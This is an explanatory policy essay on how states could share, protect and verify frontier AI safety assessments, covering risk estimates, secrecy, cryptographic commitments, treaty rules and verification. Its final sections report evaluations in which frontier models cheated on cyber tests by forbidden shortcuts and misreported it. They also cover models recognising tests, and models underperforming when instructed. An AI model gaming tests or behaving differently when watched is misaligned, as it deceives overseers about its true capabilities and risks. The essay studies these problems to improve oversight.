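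The choice of risk limit can affect the decision more than any of the tests. In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. If each attack in the invented example killed that many, the home state's estimate of 0.0075 would be 75,000 times that limit. But a home state that tolerated one extra attack per century, or 0.01 a year, would approve the release, while a recipient with a limit of 0.001 would reject it.

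The verdict also depends on whose harm the home state counts. Suppose it has 4% of the world's population, attacks are equally likely to hit anyone, and outbreaks stay local. Its own people would then suffer 0.0003 attacks a year out of the 0.0075 extra attacks worldwide, or about one every 3,300 years. A government that counted only those attacks could judge the release acceptable even though other countries bore 96% of the risk. The home state should therefore state whether its estimate covers the whole world, and give regional figures if it can.

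The baseline for a risk estimate can also change the verdict. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models, from absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the marginal risk of a new one may be close to zero. Five developers could each make that argument while the combined danger to a recipient remained high. A recipient therefore needs the marginal risk to decide whether to object to a particular release and the absolute risk to decide how well to prepare.

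Anthropic weighs benefits as well as risks when it judges its work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original safety policy called for measures that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In its February report, Anthropic concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because continuing keeps it in a position to do useful things. A foreign government might agree that the risk is low but doubt that its citizens share in those benefits. It can decide for itself only if it receives the risk estimate separately from Anthropic's verdict.

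A recipient could then use the developer's safety case as part of its own, for example one about its hospitals. Businesses that build products on frontier models have a similar need. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that these customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently offer one. Foreign governments would therefore be asking for something that developers do not yet provide to their customers.

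### How far company reports give numbers

Anthropic's February report gives the overall risk in words. It describes the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Most of the report's many numbers are inputs or test scores, such as the results of several biology tests, the number of people with filter exemptions and the size of the rewards for jailbreaks.

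The closest figure to a safeguard failure rate in the report is an older forecast that it repeats. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available at most 10–20% of the time. It later found no such jailbreak in more than six months. A recipient could start its own estimate from these figures, but they cover only public jailbreaks, and the recipient would still need its own figures for the number of attempts and the real-world uplift.

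Anthropic says it has no figure for real-world uplift because it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. These are good reasons to give a wide range, and a recipient would learn more from that range than from the phrase "very low".

In its August report, Anthropic divides the argument about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) into eight claims with sub-claims, but again states its confidence in words. It calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and an 80% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Another might read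 them as 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, more than twenty times as high.

Risk ratings expressed in words also make changes hard to interpret. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cyber security incidents. Other governments could see that the company was more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

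### Should recipients demand numbers?

The main argument against demanding numbers is that many of them would be guesses, since there is, for example, no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution wherever a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. Asking more people does not necessarily help. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, judged that a survey in Anthropic's February report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because estimates in such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

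A required number would also give developers a target. If a home state set a limit of 0.01 extra attacks a year, a developer whose first estimate was 0.02 could meet it by halving the assumed uplift, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new assumption wrong. Excessive caution would cause problems too. If a developer cautiously set each of the three inputs in the invented example three times too high, the result would be 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that estimates like this would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

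But a verbal rating depends on the same guesses and makes them harder to find. A developer that calls a risk "low" must have some idea of how many people will attempt an attack and how often the safeguards will fail, even if it never writes these down. Clymer and colleagues think that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and the invented example supports them. The figure of 0.0075 could easily be wrong, but a recipient that has the calculation can see that it disagrees with the home state mainly about safeguards, and can ask for better tests of them.

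Numbers are therefore most justified for the inputs to the risk estimate. A developer can measure how long a red team took to get past the filters, how many users have exemptions and how quickly staff fixed the last ten jailbreaks, so recipients should insist on those figures. For inputs that rest on expert judgement, such as the number of attempts, recipients should ask for a range and the reasons for it. If the developer prefers to give the final risk in words, it should define them, for example by stating that "low" means a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year.

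Numerical estimates are least useful for the risk that a model has undetected harmful aims. There is almost no measured data to base them on, so an estimate of 1% would mostly reflect the opinions of the people who chose it. A recipient would do better to ask for the full argument, the developer's confidence in each step, and the observations that would change the developer's mind.

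## What can be kept secret, and by what means?

A competitor could learn from a complete safety case how to train a similar model, a hostile state could learn which of the home state's networks are weak, and a criminal could learn how to get round the safeguards. These dangers call for different precautions, so a home state that withholds information should say which danger it is guarding against.

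### Three reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is worth money because competitors don't have it, so a recipient government can usually hold one safely if it promises not to use it commercially or pass it on. When information affects national security, the home state fears that a rival government would gain an advantage from it, so it matters a great deal who the recipient is. Information that helps an attacker is dangerous whoever holds it. If an assessment explained how to get weapon instructions out of a model, a leak could hurt the recipient as much as the home state, so the recipient has its own reason to want that passage left out.

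| Part of the assessment | Trade secrets | National security | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Show how good an unreleased product is | Show a rival how far the home state's developers have got | Usually little |
| Test questions and elicitation methods | Cost money and effort to develop | May draw on secret knowledge of weapons | Can show how to get harmful answers |
| Evidence about safeguards | Shows how the filters work | Usually little | Can reveal weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed |
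| Training methods | Among a developer's most valuable secrets | Could help a rival catch up | Usually little |
| Protection of the weights | Usually little | Could help a foreign spy | Could help a thief |
| Risk estimate | May show how heavily customers use the model | May rest on police or intelligence files | May show which attacks are likely to work |

Much of an assessment falls outside all three columns. These reasons could rarely justify hiding which harms a developer considered, whether the safeguards were on during a test, or who marked the answers.

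Article 14 of the 2001 articles doesn't mention information that helps attackers, but Commitment VII lets companies withhold details that would increase risk.

### A framework for deciding what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers the British and American institutes a way to decide what to give the other members of the Network. It starts with information that would be useful to share because it would build trust, help other institutes do their work or bring members closer to agreement. The institute then asks two questions:

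1. Is the information sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

Thurnherr sorts the institutes' information into three tiers, based on the answers to two questions. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it keeps the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case according to national priorities.

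| Tier | What the institute does | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Shares by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Decides case by case | Early research results; risk estimates and forecasts of abilities; detailed test methods; results of tests done after deployment; results of earlier tests, once the model is deployed |
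| "High trust" | Doesn't share with the Network by default | Results of tests before deployment, while the model is still undeployed; access to such a model; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; weights, private datasets and other company secrets |

Detailed test methods are in the middle tier because they would help more institutes run tests but could also help a criminal draw out the dangerous abilities being tested. Risk estimates are in the same tier partly because a criminal who read that a model was good for a particular attack might try harder to get hold of it.

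The same test results can fall into either of the upper two tiers, depending on when the institute shares them. Suppose the British institute tests a model in March and the developer releases it in May. If the institute sends the scores to the Network in April and they leak, competitors could learn what the developer is about to sell, and the developer might stop cooperating. Thurnherr also fears that a rival state could use the scores to erode the British or American lead. By June, anyone with an account can measure much of what the scores show, so a leak does less damage. Detailed results could still upset the developer, so Thurnherr leaves the decision open.

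In a transboundary assessment, the recipient needs the results in April, while it can still ask for better safeguards. The framework would be even less useful for a model that the developer only uses internally, because there may never be a release after which the results become less sensitive.

Thurnherr designed the framework to serve the two institutes that hold the information, so it suits recipients badly. A treaty on prior assessment could keep the two questions but apply them to smaller pieces of information, as Thurnherr recommends for future work. In April, for example, the home state could tell recipients that the model can break into small, unmonitored networks when its safeguards are off, but withhold the exact scores and methods until June. Competitors would learn little they could use in a month, and a health ministry could start checking which hospitals leave their networks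 unmonitored at night.

Thurnherr expects the worry about losing companies' cooperation to matter less if institutes gain the legal power to compel disclosure. The European Commission already has such a power and first used it in August 2026 to demand information about safety and cyber security from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Compulsory disclosure doesn't remove the fear of helping a rival state, which is the better argument for caution.

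### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 the US government had to decide how much to tell other countries about a danger that AI companies had discovered with unreleased models. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

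Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. The later findings, however, concern cryptography that people around the world already rely on.

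Knowledge of these findings spread in layers:

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses, from the companies | Private talks on AI and encryption began in the summer |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to call the discovery new and valid, through classified channels from its US partner | By 3 December |
| The public everywhere | That some cryptography in use is affected, and what to do about it | 2 December |

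US agencies made little information public, but it was useful. In a joint statement, they disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told these operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. A foreign ministry could follow the same advice without learning how the attacks work.

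The warning was so brief that readers couldn't tell whether the NSA meant the theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the next day that the two were separate. He wouldn't name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and said questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

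There were good reasons to say little, since naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look. Thurnherr makes the same point about leaked test results, which can draw attention to research that others had thought unpromising. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), an account of an Axios report, US intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

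However, an agency that intercepts foreign communications can benefit if foreign governments are slow to repair a weakness. No public evidence shows that this influenced the NSA, which, according to Constantin, warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. A recipient would still want someone other than an intelligence agency to decide how long the details stay secret. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so a country that learns of a weakness late permanently loses some secrets.

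*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution about publishing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to understand and repair a weakness. She also says that people trust cryptography because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it. If a rival may find the same weakness next year, secrecy protects only for a time, and the home state should use that time to warn other countries.

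Recipients need different amounts of time to repair their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, while Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. If the companies published the methods as soon as their own systems were safe, some of Britain's most important systems could remain exposed for three and a half years. A home state should therefore ask recipients how long their repairs will take before it sets a publication date.

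### Restricted documents and cleared readers

The simplest protection is a public summary with a restricted annex. The annex might hold the biology questions and the full account of each jailbreak, while the summary gives the conclusions. This takes little effort, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether the annex supports it. The home state should at least list the annex's headings, so that a recipient knows, for example, that a test of attacks on power grids exists and can ask about it.

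In a supervised reading room, officials from the recipient state read the annex on the home state's premises and leave without copies. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some high-risk AI systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop for themselves. The technical documents stay on the authority's premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may see them, though those regulators can also obtain a copy. A reading room prevents mass copying and makes leaks easier to trace. Readers can still remember a short trick, such as the wording of a jailbreak, so the home state should remove such details even from the reading-room version. A reading room also makes careful work difficult, because an official who wants to replace an assumption in a risk estimate needs a computer, several days and colleagues to consult.

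Cleared reviewers are experts whom the home state trusts with secret material and who report their conclusions to the recipient. Whitehouse did something close to this in December when he told the British public that the discovery was valid without saying what it was. The recipient has to trust the reviewer's judgement, because the reviewer can't explain the reasons for it. A country with few specialists may have nobody the home state would clear. The home state could also use clearance to keep out critics, so a treaty should let each recipient propose several names.

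Rivals have agreed on such limits before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed fixed-resolution sensors. Countries could similarly agree in advance how much detail an AI assessment gives. For a biological test, they might agree to share the type of task and the score to within ten points, but not the questions or the model's answers.

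### Sealed computers

A recipient may have secret test questions based on intelligence it has gathered, while the developer has secret weights. The test needs both, but neither side wants to give its secret to the other.

Confidential computing can let a recipient test a developer's model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. Some recent chips have a protected area, often called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer and the recipient first agree on a scoring program, which both can inspect. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the recipient loads the encrypted questions. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says this method is already possible for some kinds of verification, but warns that it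 is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. For the most sensitive work, the board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. This is evidence that the method works for question-and-answer tests of an openly available model. A test like Zero Energy would be harder to run this way, because the enclave would also have to contain or securely connect to a whole simulated company.

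An enclave that releases only a score also hides mistakes in the test. In the Network's 2024 pilot, Singapore's first score was too low because of its marking program and its limit on answer length. The institutes found this by reading the transcripts together. With a sealed test, they would have seen only that their scores differed. The parties could let the enclave release a random sample of transcripts on harmless questions, which would expose many marking faults without revealing the dangerous answers.

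### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment lets a home state fix its results before a release and reveal them later, so that it can't quietly change them in between. Take the invented model that broke into eight of twenty simulated hospital networks. The home state's institute would proceed as follows:

1. It writes its full report and has a computer generate a long random number.
2. It joins the report and the number and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the report gives a completely different fingerprint.
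3. It sends the fingerprint to the recipients before the release, and they record the date.
4. When the reason for secrecy has passed, it sends them the report and the random number.
5. Each recipient repeats the calculation. If the fingerprints match, the report is the one that the institute had before the release.

The random number prevents a recipient from guessing the score. Without it, the recipient could have calculated the fingerprints of all 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, and seen which one matched.

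Commitments take little computation and work for a model of any size, because the calculation uses only the report. The weaknesses in the December findings probably don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which is built on hash functions.

But recipients learn nothing from a commitment until the institute opens it, so it can't help a hospital prepare. It also doesn't show that the report is true. A dishonest institute could prepare two reports, one with a score of eight and one with a score of two, send a fingerprint of each and later open only the better one. Recipients should therefore accept only one fingerprint per test and compare it with those that other recipients received. The main benefit of a commitment is that it gives the home state a reason to describe the danger honestly in its summary, because the state knows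 that recipients will eventually read the original report.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea is easiest to see with a broken signature scheme. A recipient creates its own secret key, publishes the matching public key and picks a message at random. If the home state returns a valid signature on that message, it must be able to forge signatures, and the recipient has learned this without seeing the method. (This is only an analogy, since a true zero-knowledge proof wouldn't hand over a forged signature.)

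The challenge works only for complete attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK, which recovers keys within hours on a weakened version of the scheme. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat faster to break, as with AES, is harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help there, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

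For an AI evaluation, the developer would first commit to the model's weights, then prove that a model with those weights gave particular answers to the test questions. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights), each produced in under 15 minutes. Llama-3.1 405B, which the institutes tested in the 2024 pilot, is about 31 times as large. Even if each proof took only 15 minutes, a test that needed 1,000 proofs in sequence would take more than ten days. The method therefore suits short tests of smaller models better than long tests of AI agents. It also can't show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that the developer will release the same model that it tested.

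Restricted annexes and commitments are the practical choices for an exchange in the next few years, along with enclaves for tests where the recipient's questions are also secret.

### What treaties and laws protect

*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* is a treaty on moving living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, between countries. Before certain imports, the importing country must receive information about the organism and agree to the shipment. Under Article 21, the notifier (usually the exporter) may mark information as confidential, but must justify this if the importing country asks. If the importing country disagrees, it must consult the notifier and offer an internal review before disclosing the information.

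Article 21 also lists four things that the notifier can't make confidential:

- the notifier's name and address;
- a general description of the organism;
- a summary of the risk assessment, covering biological diversity and risks to human health;
- methods and plans for emergency response.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things. The purpose, according to Recital 167, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

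| Question | Cartagena Protocol, Article 21 | EU AI Act, Article 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company justify secrecy? | Yes, if the importing country asks | The article doesn't require it |
| What can never be secret? | Four items | No list |
| What may the authority request? | The article sets no limit | Only data "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and use its powers |
| What must the authority do with secret material? | Protect it, and not use it commercially without written consent | Protect it, and delete it once it is no longer needed |
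| Can the authority share it with a foreign government? | The article doesn't provide for it | Yes, where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement gives adequate protection |

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 because companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and the claim alone is often enough to block access. The Cartagena rule on justification would reduce this problem. The European duty to delete data could also cause trouble in an international exchange. If a model's safeguards failed two years after its release, a recipient would want to check the original safety case to see which assumption was wrong, but might already have had to delete it.

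Neither article transfers directly to AI. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the importing country normally has the confidential material, and the dispute is about whether that country can pass it on. With frontier AI, the home state may not want to send the material at all. A treaty would therefore have to settle what each recipient government gets, as well as what the public gets.

### What an AI list might contain

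Four of the items below adapt the Cartagena list, and the other two address problems specific to AI. The last column compares them with what the public had learned about the cryptography findings by 5 December.

| What the home state could never withhold | Cartagena counterpart | Did the public learn it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer and the responsible authority | Name and address of the notifier | Yes, but the companies only identified themselves three days after the official warning |
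| General description of the model, its stated use and who can use it | General description of the organism | No, only that the models were unreleased |
| Summary of the risk, with the harms considered and a range for the remaining danger | Summary of the risk assessment | Partly: no immediate threat, but no range and no named algorithms |
| What people should do to protect themselves, and whom to contact in an emergency | Emergency response | Mostly: the advice was to move to post-quantum cryptography |
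| Outline of the test conditions, including whether safeguards were on | None | No |
| List of what is missing, the reason for each omission and a date for reviewing it | None | Partly: the companies said they were withholding methods and timelines, but gave no review date |

The summary of the risk would cause the most disputes, because a home state could satisfy a loosely worded rule with a single sentence. A better rule would require enough detail for the recipient to identify which of its systems or people are in danger. For the cryptography findings, this would mean naming the affected algorithms. The home state could reasonably name them first to recipient governments that promised confidentiality, then to the public once the most important systems had moved to safer cryptography.

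The review date matters because some reasons for secrecy last longer than others. A test score loses most of its commercial value when the model goes on sale, and a jailbreak is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed it. A method for making a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades, so the home state could renew that omission at each review, provided it gave its reasons again.

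## How could a recipient tell whether the material is true?

An assessment that seems complete can still mislead a recipient state. The sender may lie, leave something out, or make an honest mistake. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use, so that even an accurate report of the tests gives a false picture of the model.

In the invented example, a model broke into eight of twenty simulated hospital networks. If the home state's institute had seen fourteen break-ins and reported eight, a recipient could expose the lie by repeating the test. If the institute counted correctly but wrongly believed that its simulated networks resembled real hospitals, a repeat would also give about eight, and somebody would have to review the simulation to find the error. If the model detected that it was being tested and performed worse than it would in a real attack, both a repeat and a review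 of the simulation might miss the problem.

### Why a sender might mislead

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They also have money at stake, because a bad result that delays a release by a month costs them a month's sales and may let a rival get ahead. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models.

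A developer wants its model to look as capable as possible to customers and investors, which is the opposite of its motive in a safety assessment. A recipient can therefore compare the two accounts. If the developer advertises that the model can do the work of a senior security engineer but reports in the assessment that it would hardly help an attacker, the developer should explain the difference.

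A home state that profits from the developer, or hopes to stay ahead of a rival power, may understate the risks because it expects a frank assessment to bring requests for delay. It also has a legal reason for caution, because a document predicting a harm would be evidence that the state could have foreseen it. Some home states might exaggerate what their companies can build, for example to impress a rival.

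The home state also has reasons to favour honesty. Its own people are exposed to the model, so its government wants the truth from the developer, even if it would rather not share everything with other states. If it expects to exchange assessments for years, it also has a reputation to protect, at least for claims that other governments can check once a model is on sale.

Omission is probably more common than outright lying, because it is harder to detect and easier to defend. A developer that runs ten tests and reports only the seven with good results has written nothing false. Recipients can guard against this if they receive the test plan before training, as Belfield proposes. If the plan specified three outside teams and six weeks of testing, and the final assessment describes one team and five days, the recipient can ask the developer to explain the difference.

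### Checking the figures against one another

Belfield also describes a check that outsiders can make without access to the model. The length of the training run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected abilities should be roughly in proportion, because researchers have found regular relationships between them, known as scaling laws. Outsiders can be more confident in each figure if the figures fit together, and should ask why if they don't.

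An invented declaration shows how the check works. A developer says that it will train a model for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and that it will use 40% of their capacity. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained using 10^26 operations, would therefore process about 33 trillion tokens. If the developer had declared only 3 trillion tokens, about nine-tenths of the computing would be unexplained. The developer might have planned to use the data several times, or it might be training a second, undeclared model.

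The last step, from compute to abilities, used to be fairly reliable. A recipient could look up what earlier models trained with 10^26 operations could do and expect something similar or slightly better. This works much less well now. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Those outsiders were in a recipient state's position, and their estimates were wrong even though nobody had given them false numbers.

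Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, weakens the check further. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as "pretraining loss". Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical loss. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The index scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but a recipient that knew only the loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

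A recipient can therefore no longer treat a surprisingly strong model from a small training run as a sign of false reporting, or be confident that a small run will produce a weak model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that methods new in 2026 had cut the compute needed to about a third.

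The rest of the check is still useful, because the figures for chips, days and operations must be consistent with each other whatever algorithm the developer used. Recipients can also get some of these figures from other sources. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power verifies the notice before it provides the chips. The board warns that developers might evade some hardware checks by renting data centres in other countries.

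*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything it uses its chips for, and that auditors check the log. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be good accounting, but if a company used 2 × 10^27 operations a year, the error could still be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to hide a training run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models.

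### Honest mistakes and the Nimrod inquiry

Critics of safety cases think the method encourages confirmation bias, because engineers who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

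The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. Escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, commissioned by the Ministry of Defence, that was meant to find this kind of danger.

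The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for about thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. About 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when BAE Systems presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave also found that the company had deliberately not told its customer how much was left, so a recipient may face concealment as well as honest error in the same document.

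AI developers could easily make the Nimrod assumption. A company whose earlier models caused no catastrophe may conclude that its methods work, although those models may have been harmless only because they were weak.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias can be corrected by independent reviewers, whose job is to find what the authors missed. In one AI example, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and criticised some of the evidence. It had received the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A recipient that reads such a review alongside the report learns where the reviewer found the argument weak.

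The Nimrod safety case also had an independent reviewer, but according to Haddon-Cave, that reviewer, QinetiQ, supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The reply to the critics is therefore right only if the reviewers do the work and have reason to object. A recipient should ask to see the objections that reviewers raised, how the developer answered each one, and which remain unresolved. If there are no objections, the reviewers may have found no flaws, but more likely they didn't look hard enough.

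### Cheating in tests

In July 2026, the UK institute (AISI) studied another source of error, cheating by the model being tested. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. In the institute's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack. A model cheats if, for example, it searches the internet for the answer.

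A second AI model read the record of each run and marked any cheating. The researchers checked this monitor against cases they had found by hand, but it may still have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
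| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models cheated without being prompted to. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones, and the institute thinks training methods matter more than ability. Asking the models afterwards was of limited use, since they said their own cheating was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

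Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. If a report lists 30 of 100 tasks as solved, but the model cheated on 11 of those 30 without the testers noticing, its score without cheating could be as low as 19. The institute reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand and believes that none of them includes a successful cheat. A recipient should ask whether the home state's testers also read their transcripts by hand.

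METR (2026) found in June that the treatment of cheating can matter a lot when measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of work for a human expert) that the model completes half the time. The model it was measuring, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
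|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

A home state could truthfully report any of these figures, although the largest is more than twenty times the smallest. METR, the independent evaluator, considered none of them a robust measurement and judged the model's abilities partly from other scores that OpenAI, the developer, had supplied. A test record should therefore state how many runs involved cheating and how the testers scored them.

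### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more worrying because it can make a model look safer than it is. In an early measurement, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

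By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was hampering safety evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the evaluator Apollo Research saw no flagrant misbehaviour in early tests but found that the model's outputs very often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. METR also found "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

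A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously. The summary dates from January, and stronger models have come out since.

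If a model can recognise tests, its results can make it look much safer than it is. For example, a model might take a harmful action in 10% of real tasks, but recognise 80% of tests and behave perfectly in those. Testers would then see harmful actions in only 2% of runs (0.2 × 10%), and the recipient would underestimate the rate of harmful actions fivefold. Running ten times as many tests would still give 2%.

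Test awareness affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may not have tried. A recipient can therefore put more trust in results that show danger than in results that show safety. That is a problem for early safety cases, most of which rest on a model's inability to do harm. When the home state shares results that suggest such an inability, it should report how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. Records from ordinary use would also help, since models have less reason to think they are being tested there.

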